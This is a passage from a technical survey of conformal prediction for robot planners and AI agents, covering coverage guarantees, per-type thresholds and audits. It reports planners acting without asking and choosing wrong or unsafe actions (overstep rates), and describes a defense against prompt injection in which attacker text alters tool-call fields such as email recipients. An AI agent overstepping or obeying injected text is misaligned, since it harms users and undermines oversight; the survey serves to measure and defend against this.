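These guarantees average over calibration sets, but an owner has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) bounds the coverage of the weighted threshold for the set the owner collected. Earlier bounds divided the number of calibration tasks by the largest weight. Pournaderi shows that, apart from smaller terms, the divisor is the average weight among the fraction alpha of tasks in use that have the largest weights.

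His main example is a group that makes up 0.05 percent of the calibration data and 1 percent of the cases in use, so each of its examples has a weight of about 21. With an alpha of 0.05, the group accounts for only about one of the five percentage points that matter. Ordinary cases with weights near 1 make up the rest, so the average weight is 5.2. A calibration set of 2,000 is then equivalent to about 385 examples instead of 95.

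On average, only one of those 2,000 would come from the rare group. The improvement is possible because the overall guarantee can hold even if the group is missed completely, so the improvement doesn't help an owner who cares about that group.

The kitchen robot whose share of hazardous tasks rises to 20 percent gets no such saving. Hazardous tasks more than fill the worst 10 percent, so the average weight there is 4, the same as the largest weight, and 400 calibration tasks are worth about 100. The rule of thumb gave 271, which would be right if the weights were unrelated to the scores. Here the hazardous tasks have both the largest weights and the highest scores, which is the worst case in Pournaderi's analysis.

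Pournaderi turns the bound into a procedure that raises the coverage level until the guarantee holds for nearly all calibration sets. For this robot, a 90 percent target with 99 percent confidence requires a weighted level of about 99.96 percent, so the threshold becomes the highest score among all 400 tasks. Without the change in mix, the 374th smallest score would be enough. With any larger change, the procedure would keep every option and the robot would always ask. Better methods could reduce the increase in the threshold but not eliminate it, because Pournaderi also proves that, for any threshold rule, some distribution of scores makes coverage differ from the target by an amount that grows with the shift.

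If the weights are estimates, errors in them can lower coverage further, but only to the extent that the errors are related to the scores. For example, overestimating the share of drinks requests relative to laundry requests does not lower coverage if both types have the same distribution of scores.

### Types that the calibration set does not contain

None of these methods guarantees coverage for a type that is missing from the calibration set. If someone asks a robot calibrated on kitchen tasks to fetch their heart medicine, there are no scores for computing that type's threshold and no calibration task that could be given more weight to represent it. Tibshirani and colleagues explicitly require that every input that can occur in use could also have occurred in calibration.

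Bhattacharyya and Barber treat a type missing from the calibration set as if all its scores were infinite. If medicine requests are missing and make up 4 percent of tasks, the threshold has to cover 93.75 percent of the rest, which keeps overall coverage near 90 percent even if the planner misses every medicine request. If they make up more than 10 percent, the threshold is infinite and the robot always asks. The owner therefore has to know how common the missing type is.

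Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, study milder cases, in which the calibration data barely cover some of the new inputs. The estimated weights then become extreme, which sharply reduces the effective sample size. One version of their method makes no prediction for inputs that the calibration data support poorly, and its coverage results apply only to the rest. The user sets the minimum share of inputs the method must accept, so a high setting can force it to accept inputs with little support. In tests on predicting molecular properties, the overall approach more than halved the gap between actual and target coverage compared with earlier methods.

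A robot declines to predict by asking a person. The owner can add a type called "none of these" with an infinite threshold, so that the planner asks whenever a request fits no calibrated type. The prediction set for this type keeps every option, including "an option not listed here", so it always contains the correct action. The cautious rule alone does not provide this protection, because its proof requires the true type to be on the list of plausible types, and a classifier with only kitchen types will never list medicine.

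How well this works depends on how often the planner recognizes that nothing fits. If it classifies a quarter of medicine requests as a kitchen type, coverage of medicine requests could be as low as 75 percent. A conformal test calibrated on familiar requests can limit how often the planner mistakes a familiar request for a new one, but limiting the opposite mistake requires examples of the new type. An owner can roughly estimate how often the planner recognizes a new type by removing each known type in turn from the classifier's training data and counting how often the classifier answers "none of these" to requests of that type. This estimate could be too high if the next unfamiliar request looks more like a kitchen task than the removed types did.

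## Errors among the actions taken without asking

A robot that asks about unfamiliar requests still does many tasks alone. Nobody checks its choice on those tasks, so the owner needs to know how often it is wrong there. The relevant measure is coverage given a single-option set:

P(Y ∈ C(X) given that C(X) contains exactly one option).

One minus this number is the error rate among unaided actions. Marginal coverage also counts the tasks in which a person chooses, so it can be high even if the robot is often wrong when it acts without asking. A later section reports a similar measure, the overstep rate, for another planner.

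### What marginal coverage allows

In KnowNo's kitchen trials, the planner failed on 13 percent of tasks and asked for help on 67 percent, so it acted alone on 33 percent. If every failure happened when it acted alone, it was wrong on 39 percent of those tasks (13/33). The 85 percent guarantee would allow 45 percent (15/33). As with a rare task type, the highest possible error rate is the overall miss rate divided by the group's share of tasks, and here the group is the tasks the robot does alone. The more often a robot asks for help, the less its marginal guarantee limits errors on the remaining tasks.

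When the planner in the same experiment always took its top-ranked option and never asked for help, it was wrong on 38 percent of tasks. An error rate of 39 percent on the tasks the robot did alone would therefore mean that its decision to act alone carried no information about whether that option was right. The published averages don't rule this out.

The true rate is probably lower, because some misses occur when the set is empty or has several options, and the person then halts the robot before it does anything wrong.

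With only two possible answers, a set of two always contains the right one, so every miss comes from an empty or single-option set. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives the error rate of single-option predictions for this case as the overall miss rate minus the rate of empty sets, all divided by the rate of single-option sets. The paper notes that the formula has little practical use as a guarantee because nobody knows the last two rates in advance.

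The problem can be severe in drug screening. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of prediction sets for whether a compound is active against a disease target. The permitted miss rate was 1 percent, but more than 30 percent of the sets containing only "active" were wrong. An overall miss rate of 1 percent allows this if such sets make up no more than about 3 percent of all sets.

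A single-option set also doesn't imply high confidence, because the rule requires only that the runner-up fall below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.25, the planner acts alone on an option with a confidence of 0.28 if the other four have 0.18 each. If those confidences are accurate, it is wrong in 72 percent of such cases. Methods such as *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* therefore call for caution. They produce more single-option sets while keeping marginal coverage, so the planner asks fewer questions, but the guarantee does not limit how many of the extra unaided actions are wrong.

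### Measured error rates

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system is right when its prediction set has one option. In their system, Conformal Social Choice, three language models debate a multiple-choice question over four rounds. In each round, every model gives a probability for each answer, and the system averages the models' probabilities and applies a conformal threshold calibrated for that round. It answers by itself if one option remains and passes the question to a person if several remain.

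The first round gives the cleanest comparison, since the system has not yet removed any questions. The target was 95 percent coverage, and half of each question set served for calibration. LogiQA is a set of logic questions with four options, and the other rows are subjects from MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. The maximum is the miss rate divided by the share answered alone:

| Questions | Misses overall | Answered alone | Highest possible error rate when alone | Measured error rate when alone |
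|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 4.8% | 14.6% | 33% | 9.0% |
| Health | 3.7% | 20.3% | 18% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 6.2% | 26.8% | 23% | 3.1% |
| Physics | 4.9% | 47.8% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Mathematics | 5.5% | 74.9% | 7% | 3.6% |

The measured rates are well below the maximum because only between an eighth and a half of the misses occurred in single-option sets. If the kitchen trials followed the same pattern, between 5 and 20 percent of KnowNo's unaided actions were wrong. This is a rough guess because the pattern comes from exam questions rather than kitchen requests.

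On LogiQA, the system met its 95 percent coverage target but was wrong on 9 percent of the roughly 630 questions it answered without asking for help. The health figure is based on only about 83 answers.

Conformal Social Choice stops at the first round in which the set has one option, rather than at a fixed round, and this makes the error rate worse. On LogiQA, the error rate was 10.9 percent among questions that first reached a single option in the second round. It was about 19 percent among those that took until the third or fourth, which were the questions the models found hard, although few questions stopped that late.

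Wang and colleagues write that "Coverage is not guaranteed after adaptive stopping". The 5 percent limit applies to each round separately, so misses can add up across rounds as they do over the steps of a long task. Over four rounds, the chance that at least one set omits the right answer can reach 20 percent, and the system may stop at that set. A robot that rewords its prompt and tries again until one option remains has the same problem.

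Calibrating every round at a 1.25 percent error rate would restore 95 percent coverage for whichever set the system stopped at. But the system would pass more questions to people, and the guarantee would still be an average over all questions, including those that people answer.

Refusing to act improved accuracy. On law questions, a rule that stopped when all three models agreed was right on 67.9 percent of the questions it settled before the last round. Stopping at a single-option set raised this to 90.0 percent, but only 6.2 percent of law questions produced such a set.

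Simpler rules did about as well as prediction sets. On the MMLU-Pro questions where all three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer, the final prediction set had several options 81.9 percent of the time. A cutoff of 0.95 on the top probability flagged 79.4 percent of these questions and raised fewer false alarms when the models agreed on the right answer.

### Why calibration by task type does not settle it

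Separate thresholds for each task type ensure coverage within the type, but the misses can still gather in the tasks that the robot does alone. Suppose the owner has plenty of calibration data for microwave tasks, and these fall into three kinds:

- In 70 percent, the model gives one bowl 0.50 and the other 0.45, and either may be right.
- In 10 percent, it gives the right bowl 0.98.
- In 20 percent, it strongly favors the wrong bowl, and the right one gets a confidence spread evenly between 0 and 0.30.

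To reach 90 percent coverage, the threshold has to keep the right bowl in half of the tasks where the model favors the wrong one. The confidence cutoff is therefore 0.15:

| Share of microwave tasks | Confidence in the right bowl | Prediction set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.45 or 0.50 | Both bowls | Robot asks |
| 10% | 0.98 | Right bowl | Robot acts correctly |
| 10% | 0.15 to 0.30 | Both bowls | Robot asks |
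| 10% | Below 0.15 | Wrong bowl | Robot acts wrongly |

Coverage for microwave tasks is exactly 90 percent, and all the misses occur in single-option sets. The robot acts without asking on 20 percent of microwave tasks, and it is wrong in half of those cases.

### Why the number of options is not an ordinary task type

Mondrian calibration can't fix this by giving tasks with one option in the set their own threshold, because it needs a rule that sorts tasks without using the threshold. The number of options in the set depends on the threshold, which depends on the calibration tasks and their correct actions.

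The rank argument also fails once we know that the new task's set has one option, because the task's score is no longer equally likely to hold any rank. In the microwave example, 70 percent of the calibration tasks have two evenly matched bowls, with scores of 0.50 or 0.55. A task whose set has one option has a score of either 0.02 or above 0.85, so most of the calibration scores are uninformative about it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates warn about the same effect whenever someone uses the data to choose which predictions to look at.

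One solution is to compute the cutoff from a separate batch of tasks and keep it fixed. Whether exactly one option reaches the cutoff then depends only on the new task's input, so the owner can calibrate the tasks where this happens on a second batch, like any other type of task.

The owner can also use the second batch to count errors. If the robot is right on all of the first 29 tasks it would do alone, the owner can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such tasks is below 10 percent, assuming independent draws. With one error, the owner needs 46 such tasks for the same confidence. If the robot acts alone a third of the time, as KnowNo did, the owner needs to label about 88 tasks to get 29 that it would do alone, which takes about 20 minutes at the speed Ren and colleagues report.

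### Calibrating on comparable tasks

Jin and Ren avoid splitting the data. Their method, called JOMI, provides selection-conditional coverage, which means coverage at the stated level among the tasks that a given rule selects. Here the rule selects tasks whose ordinary prediction set, which they call the preliminary set, has one option. For the kitchen robot, the method works as follows:

1. Build the preliminary set with the ordinary threshold. If it has several options, ask as usual.
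2. If it has one, take each of the five options in turn and assume that it is correct.
3. Swap the new task with each calibration task and recompute the threshold. Keep the calibration task if its own set would then have one option. The tasks kept are the reference set.
4. Compute a threshold from the reference set alone, and keep the assumed option if its score is at most that threshold.

Because the swap treats the new task and the calibration tasks alike, each task in the reference set could have been the new one and would have passed the same selection. The rank argument therefore works again within this group. A swap changes only one score and moves the ordinary threshold by at most one rank, so the reference set is nearly the same as the group of calibration tasks with single-option sets. With five options and 400 calibration tasks, the method checks 2,000 swaps, which takes little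 compute.

Theorem 1 of Jin and Ren guarantees at least 90 percent coverage among the selected tasks at any sample size. It requires exchangeability and a selection rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration tasks. The guarantee still averages over calibration sets.

One test of JOMI used predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care, with 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing. The rule selected patients whose predicted range was at most five days wide. Ordinary conformal ranges covered these patients less often than promised, while JOMI reached the target by widening the ranges. In other tests, ordinary conformal prediction covered the selected cases too often or too rarely depending on the nonconformity score, so an owner cannot assume that it will cover them at least as often as promised.

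In the microwave example, the reference set is the tasks with one option, which are 20 percent of the total. To cover 90 percent of those, the cutoff has to fall from 0.15 to 0.03. With the old cutoff, the robot did 10 of every 100 microwave tasks correctly and 10 wrongly without asking. With the new one, it asks about eight of the 10 it got wrong and still does the other two wrongly.

This is a large improvement, but the robot now does 12 tasks alone and gets 2 wrong, an error rate of 17 percent. The guarantee applies to all 20 tasks whose preliminary set has one option, and 2 misses in 20 is 10 percent. The robot then acts alone only if the new set also has one option, and the theorem does not cover this second selection. An owner who wants at most 10 percent errors among the unaided actions needs a higher coverage level at the last step, about 94.4 percent here, and can find it only by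 checking labeled tasks.

The method also needs enough reference tasks. If the robot acts alone on a third of 400 calibration tasks, it has about 130 reference tasks, which is plenty. If the owner also wants the guarantee to hold for microwave tasks on their own, and these are 5 percent of the total, only about seven remain. A 90 percent target requires at least nine, so the robot would ask about every microwave task.

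Some methods instead control the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected prediction sets that miss the correct answer. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) does this for a batch of predictions. For a robot that handles one request at a time, this adds nothing to marginal coverage. Jin and Ren point out that with a single task, the false coverage rate is the probability that the rule selects the task and the set misses, which marginal coverage already keeps at or below alpha.

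### Limiting wrong actions per instruction

The joint risk is the probability, over all tasks, that the robot acts alone and is wrong. An owner can use it to estimate how many unchecked mistakes to expect per hundred requests, and can use the error rate among unaided actions to judge how far to trust one of them. At KnowNo's 13 percent failure rate, unaided mistakes average at most 13 per hundred requests, even if they make up 39 percent of unaided actions.

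*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) directly controls the joint risk when translating English robot instructions into formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Because a robot can execute only one formula, the system either accepts or withholds the language model's translation instead of returning a set of candidates.

Two checks give each translation a suspicion score. In the first, one language model turns the formula back into English and another judges how well the result matches the instruction. In the second, the system translates the instruction five times and measures how often the formulas agree. The system sets the highest score cutoff that keeps the joint risk within a budget, and accepts translations at or below it. With 200 calibration instructions and a budget of 10 percent, it can accept at most 19 wrong translations in the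 calibration set, because (19 + 1)/201 is just under 0.10.

The model mistranslated between 42 and 55 percent of instructions into STL, one of the logics, depending on difficulty. With separate thresholds for three difficulty levels and six budgets, the average joint risk stayed within the budget or within sampling error of it. A baseline that set the acceptance cutoff by the ordinary conformal rule exceeded the budget in 13 of the 18 settings. With a 5 percent budget, it accepted a wrong formula for 48.5 percent of the hardest instructions. A stricter coverage target raises the score cutoff, so the baseline accepts more translations.

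Controlling the joint risk can still leave a high error rate among the accepted formulas. With all STL instructions calibrated together and a joint-risk budget of 10 percent, the system accepted 34.7 percent of translations. If it used the whole budget, 29 percent of the accepted formulas were wrong.

A smaller budget would not solve this with the same data. Keeping errors below 10 percent of accepted formulas while accepting no more than 34.7 percent would require a budget under 3.5 percent. Wang and colleagues calculate that their calibration set cannot support a budget below 4.8 percent, because wrong translations appear even among those with the best scores. Below that, the system withholds every translation. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level can raise this minimum further.

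## Coverage measured by task type in planners and agents

Ren and colleagues report one success rate for all seven kinds of request in their kitchen trials, so the results don't show how the planner did on the unsafe ones. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) came closer to showing this in *Introspective Planning*, where they measured the coverage of KnowNo's method on a set of only safety-critical tasks.

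### A planner on safety-critical requests

Their benchmark, Safe Mobile Manipulation, adds an oven, a fryer, and trays, pans and bowls of many materials to KnowNo's kitchen. It has 400 calibration tasks and 200 test tasks, which mix safety-related requests with ordinary ones. Another 200 scenes are all safety-critical and come in three kinds:

1. Ambiguous requests that become clear once safety counts, such as a choice between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave.
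2. Requests that stay ambiguous even then, such as a choice among stainless steel, plastic and ceramic bowls.
3. Clear but unsafe requests, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave".

With GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85 percent, KnowNo's method covered 83.0 percent of the safety-critical tasks, compared with 84.5 percent of the mixed test set. A pooled threshold can have far lower coverage than this on a hazardous task type. Every percentage that Liang and colleagues report for the safety-critical set is a whole number, which would be unlikely with 200 tasks and suggests that they tested only 100. If so, the 95 percent confidence interval for coverage on that set is about 74 to 90 percent.

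The design also helped because Liang and colleagues added safety scenes to the calibration set as well as the test set, so these scenes influenced the threshold. In a home where such requests are rare, safety scenes would have little influence on the threshold.

The 83 percent is also an average over the three kinds of request, and Liang and colleagues don't report coverage for each. If the kinds were equally common, coverage could be 100 percent on two of them and 49 percent on the third.

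In 64 percent of the safety-critical tasks, KnowNo's prediction set contained a potentially unsafe option. A set with both the plastic and the metal bowl counts as covered because it includes the right answer, but the person has to reject the unsafe metal bowl. The robot asked for help on 78 percent of these tasks, so its safety depended heavily on people answering carefully.

Liang and colleagues' own method, introspective planning, gives the model worked explanations to learn from. The model first writes down, for 400 example tasks, why the valid options are valid. For a new task, it retrieves the three most similar explanations and reasons from them before it chooses. The planner can then apply a conformal threshold or simply let the model name the valid options, which comes with no guarantee. On the mixed test set, the results were:

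| Measure | KnowNo's method | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked although the request was clear (share of clear requests) | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Potentially unsafe option in the set | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Chose an unsafe action without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Overstep rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

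The rates of unsafe unaided choices correspond to two, three and one of 200 tasks, too few to rank the methods. Two cases in 200 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent. Liang and colleagues report neither the rate of unsafe unaided choices nor the overstep rate for the safety-critical set, where both rates would matter most. They also report no results on that set for introspective planning with a conformal threshold.

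The overstep rate is the share of unaided choices that were wrong or overconfident. It probably overstates the error rate, because it seems to count some lucky guesses. In a related test, one baseline missed the person's intent on 3 percent of all tasks but overstepped on about 5.4 percent. The difference must be tasks where it guessed right without asking.

Even so, the figures are high. KnowNo's method missed 15.5 percent of tasks and did not ask on 22.5 percent, so it could have been wrong on as many as 69 percent of the tasks where it acted alone. The overstep rate of 35.3 percent is about half that maximum. The earlier estimate of 5 to 20 percent for the original kitchen trials came from exam questions and may be too low.

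The overstep rate can also differ between models when coverage is the same. On a test set with the same mix of request types as KnowNo's kitchen, KnowNo's method covered 83.0 percent of tasks with either GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5, but its overstep rate was 37.5 percent with GPT-4 and 58.8 percent with GPT-3.5.

Liang and colleagues also tested 200 ambiguous and 200 unambiguous tasks separately. With GPT-4, KnowNo's method covered 93.5 percent of the ambiguous tasks and 95.0 percent of the unambiguous ones. Its coverage on the mixed set was 83.0 percent. A mixture cannot have lower coverage than all of its parts, so the separate sets can't be samples of the mixed set's two halves. Their results therefore don't show how coverage on the mixed set differed between ambiguous and unambiguous requests.

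### One threshold compared with several

Direct comparisons of pooled and separate thresholds come from systems less like household robots, including software agents. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands with named fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the body, but it should not determine the recipient.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) treats each field's role as its type. A detector scores how strongly outside text influenced the field, and the system lets the field through if the score is at most a threshold. Otherwise it restores a trusted value, blocks the call or passes it to a person. A violation occurs when an attacker's text changes a field against the user's wishes and the system lets the field through. The aim is to keep the violation rate within a chosen budget,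 which serves as alpha.

Target fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12 percent of all fields. By the same alpha/p inequality as for rare task types, a 1 percent violation budget across all fields permits violations in about 8 percent of target fields.

With a pooled threshold and a 10 percent budget for overall violations, the system let through violations in 10.5 percent of target fields when the agent ran on GPT-4o. On a second benchmark, the overall violation rate was 2.9 percent, within budget, but the system let through every target field that an attacker had changed. With separate thresholds, Rahman and colleagues observed no violations in target fields in either test.

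These violation rates are uncertain. Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, the rate for GPT-4o with the pooled threshold is 5.0 percent instead of 10.5. With separate thresholds, the test found no violations, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.1 percent, about twice the test's 1 percent budget.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, ran a broader comparison on 15 two-class data sets in which one class is rare, such as loan defaults or machine failures. They trained seven kinds of classifier with three ways of adjusting the probabilities and ten random splits, for 3,150 runs in all. Like KnowNo, their system refers a case to a person unless the prediction set has exactly one label. It uses a separate threshold for each true class, so the guarantee is label-conditional.

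In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) studied forecasts instead of actions. They computed an hourly quality score for each of 50 AI agents from benchmark results, usage figures and online comments, and built conformal ranges for each agent's future score. They split the agents into 35 stable and 15 volatile ones by how much opinions differed between online platforms.

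The first three rows below come from Singh and colleagues and the last from Gao and colleagues:

| Group | Share of cases | Target | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of a truck component | 1.7% | 90% | 0.8% | 89.8% |
| Credit card defaults | 22.1% | 90% | 57.7% | 90.3% |
| Rare class, average of 15 data sets | 0.17% to 30% | 90% | 30.5% | 92.2% |
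| Volatile agents | 30% | 80% | 64.6% | 80.4% |

The alpha/p bound permits zero coverage of the truck failures, and coverage with the pooled threshold was within one percentage point of zero. For the credit card defaults, the bound permits coverage as low as 54.8 percent, and measured coverage was 57.7 percent. If overall coverage was 90 percent, missed defaulters made up 9.3 of the 10 percentage points of allowed misses. Coverage of a rare class in two-class data can therefore come close to the worst case, because a classifier that rarely predicts that class almost always gives it low confidence. A planner that chooses among five options has no such built-in bias toward the routine answer, so its shortfall could be smaller.

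The figures from Gao and colleagues need more caution because they conflict with each other. The researchers report a mean coverage of 80.4 percent over all 50 agents with the pooled threshold, but 35 agents at 80 percent and 15 at 64.6 percent average about 75.4 percent. They also report five volatile agents with coverage below 75 percent in one place and 11 in another. The improvement from separate thresholds is plausible, but its size is doubtful.

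### What the separate thresholds cost

In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, separate thresholds improved coverage but raised the average share of cases passed to a person from 12.5 to 38.3 percent. For Gao and colleagues' volatile agents, better coverage required forecast ranges that were 22 percent wider.

Scores that adapt to each case passed fewer cases to a person but also covered fewer rare cases. Singh and colleagues tested one such score, which adds up probabilities, with a pooled threshold. It covered 55.6 percent of rare cases and passed 19.8 percent of all cases to a person.

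In Rahman and colleagues' tests of tool calls, agents completed fewer tasks with separate thresholds than with a pooled one. Without any defense, they completed 35.1 percent of tasks as intended. When the system rejected every flagged call, they completed 27.4 percent with the pooled threshold and 9.9 percent with separate thresholds. When it restored trusted values in flagged fields, they completed 35.0 and 25.2 percent, respectively. Part of the gap between pooled and separate thresholds comes from the target rather than the grouping, because the pooled threshold had a 10 percent budget and the most sensitive roles had budgets of 1 or 2 percent.

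Rahman and colleagues estimated these shares by replaying recorded runs, so the agents could not try another route after a block. No person took part either. A planner that asks for help might complete more of the tasks if someone answers its questions.

Fields that hold passwords and other credentials were too rare for a threshold of their own. Each calibration set had between 0 and 22 of them, depending on the model and the split, and a budget of 1 percent needs at least 99. Rahman and colleagues therefore merged them with the other high-risk roles. The guarantee applies to the merged group as a whole, so violations could again be concentrated in its rarest roles.

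### Separate thresholds under changed conditions

Rahman and colleagues also applied their thresholds unchanged to eight new combinations of model and attack, with 20 random splits. Separate thresholds kept target fields within a 2 percent budget in every case, while a pooled conformal threshold did so in 57.5 percent of cases. Separate thresholds chosen without the conformal correction also stayed within budget every time, so the grouping mattered more than the exact rank of the threshold.

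The benefit also held when the system misread some field types. Violations in target fields rose to 1.9 percent when the test assigned wrong roles to 10 percent of fields at random, and to 4.5 percent when it did so for 30 percent. Both rates were less than half those with a single fixed threshold. An attacker who could choose which fields the system misread might do more harm than random errors.

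Image classifiers gave a much worse result. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested three families of vision-language models, which label a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. They set thresholds on ordinary photographs, using the score that adds up probabilities and a 90 percent coverage target, then applied those thresholds to sketches of the same 1,000 classes.

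Overall coverage on the sketches was about 86 percent for all three model families. But coverage of the worst class was zero, and 10 to 12 percent of classes had coverage below 70 percent. Larger models recognized more sketches correctly, but the share of classes below 70 percent stayed between 10 and 13 percent.

Separate thresholds for each class helped only on photographs, where they raised coverage of the worst class from about 20 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On sketches, the worst class stayed at zero. For CLIP, one of the three families, the average set grew from 26.7 to 45.3 labels. A class that needed a large threshold for photographs often did not need one for sketches, and vice versa. The rank correlation between the two sets of thresholds was at most 0.20, where 1 means the same order.

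Raising the overall coverage target did not fix the low coverage of the worst class. With a 99.9 percent target, CLIP's worst-class coverage was only 31 percent, although the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. New thresholds calibrated on labeled sketches raised worst-class coverage to 75 percent, with an average set of 39.2 labels. With 15 labeled sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, worst-class coverage was about 53 percent, and with five or fewer per class, the method had to keep every label.

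The two studies' results probably differ because one changed the model and the other changed the images. A field that names a recipient has the same role whichever model fills it in, but an easy class can become hard when sketches replace photographs. Moving a robot to a kitchen with different lighting or unfamiliar crockery may be more like changing the images.

Sharma and Dutta's classes are kinds of object, not task types, and their systems don't ask for help. Sharma and Dutta did test a rule that resembles asking, which accepts only pictures whose prediction set has at most five labels and leaves the hard ones to somebody else. The rule accepted 47 to 74 percent of sketches, with coverage of 88 to 90 percent among them, but no theorem guarantees coverage for the accepted pictures.

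### Auditing a planner by type

An owner can measure coverage by task type on labeled tasks not used in calibration. The calibration tasks are unsuitable because the threshold was chosen from their scores. If the owner sets the threshold for hazardous tasks at the 19th smallest of 20 calibration scores, 19 of those 20 tasks are covered regardless of the planner's coverage on new tasks.

1. Fix the list of types and the target before looking at any results.
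2. Collect new tasks of each type in the place where the robot will work, and label them with their correct actions.
3. Run the planner with its final thresholds. For each task, record the prediction set and whether the robot asked.
4. For each type, count the tasks whose set contains the correct action, and compute a confidence interval. Count wrong unaided actions separately.

Sharma and Dutta's results show why the audit tasks have to come from the place where the robot is used. A class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs barely predicted whether it would fail on sketches, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.19. The owner also has to label a random sample of the tasks the robot did alone, because a log of its work is not enough.

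The standard interval for a count like this is the exact binomial one, or Clopper–Pearson interval. If the planner covers 18 of 20 hazardous tasks, the 95 percent interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. The chance of 18 or more successes is 2.5 percent if true coverage is at the lower end, and the chance of 18 or fewer is 2.5 percent if it is at the upper end.

| Tasks of the type | Covered | 95 percent interval |
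|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

These numbers are per type, not in total, so the owner again has to collect extra tasks of the rare types.

These intervals assume independent tasks, so they are too narrow when the same scene is repeated. Rahman and colleagues face the same problem when an agent run contains several fields with the same role, and suggest using one field per run.

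Strict targets require much larger audits. To be 95 percent confident that the planner misses at most 1 percent of stove tasks, an owner needs to test 299 of them with no misses. Rahman and colleagues estimated that they would need about 300 credential fields. They had about 91 across all six models, enough to support a miss-rate limit of about 3 percent.

### Searching many types for the worst

Suppose an owner audits 20 task types with 20 tasks each, and the planner's true coverage is exactly 90 percent on every type. The probability that at least one type shows five or more misses is 59 percent, so chance alone can easily produce a worst result of 75 percent. If the owner had singled out one type in advance, five or more misses on it would be fair evidence of a problem, since that happens only 4.3 percent of the time when true coverage is 90 percent.

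The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of types. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent across 20 types, the owner tests each one at 0.25 percent. The interval for 18 out of 20 then widens to between 56 and nearly 100 percent. The correction also makes real problems harder to find, as these figures for a type with a true coverage of 70 percent show:

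| Tasks per type | Misses that raise an alarm, one type | Chance of catching the problem | Misses that raise an alarm, 20 types | Chance of catching the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 76% | 7 | 39% |
| 50 | 10 | 96% | 13 | 78% |
| 100 | 16 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |

Labeling 50 tasks for each of 20 types, or 1,000 tasks in all, would take nearly four hours at the speed Ren and colleagues report for single-step tasks.

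Rahman and colleagues use the same division to set thresholds, so that all their budgets hold at once with a chosen probability. They also tried a more elaborate split of the error allowance between groups, but it did no better than an equal one.

Sharma and Dutta instead simulate the audit of a planner with no weak type. They give every class a true coverage of 90 percent, draw random results for the number of images it actually has, and record the lowest class. They repeat this many times to see how low the worst class can fall by chance. With 1,000 classes and 50 images each, the lowest is typically near 74 percent, and a score below 70 percent is very unlikely for any class. Chance therefore does not explain the hundred or more classes below 70 percent on sketches. The simulation also works when types have unequal numbers of tasks, provided the owner compares how improbable each result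 is. Comparing raw percentages would nearly always point to the smallest type.

When an owner has no list of task types, a program can search for inputs on which the model is likely to fail. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes training a second model to identify such inputs, using recent labeled data from deployment. The method guarantees marginal coverage and aims to improve coverage on those inputs, but doesn't guarantee the improvement. Such a program can examine far more groups than a person would list, and it may be impossible to count them for a Bonferroni correction.

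The owner picks the most suspicious type from the first audit, collects 50 new tasks of that type, and tests it alone at the ordinary 5 percent level. No correction for multiple tests is needed because the new tasks are used to test only one type. Ten or more misses are good evidence that the type's coverage is below 90 percent. Labeling 50 single-step tasks takes about 11 minutes.
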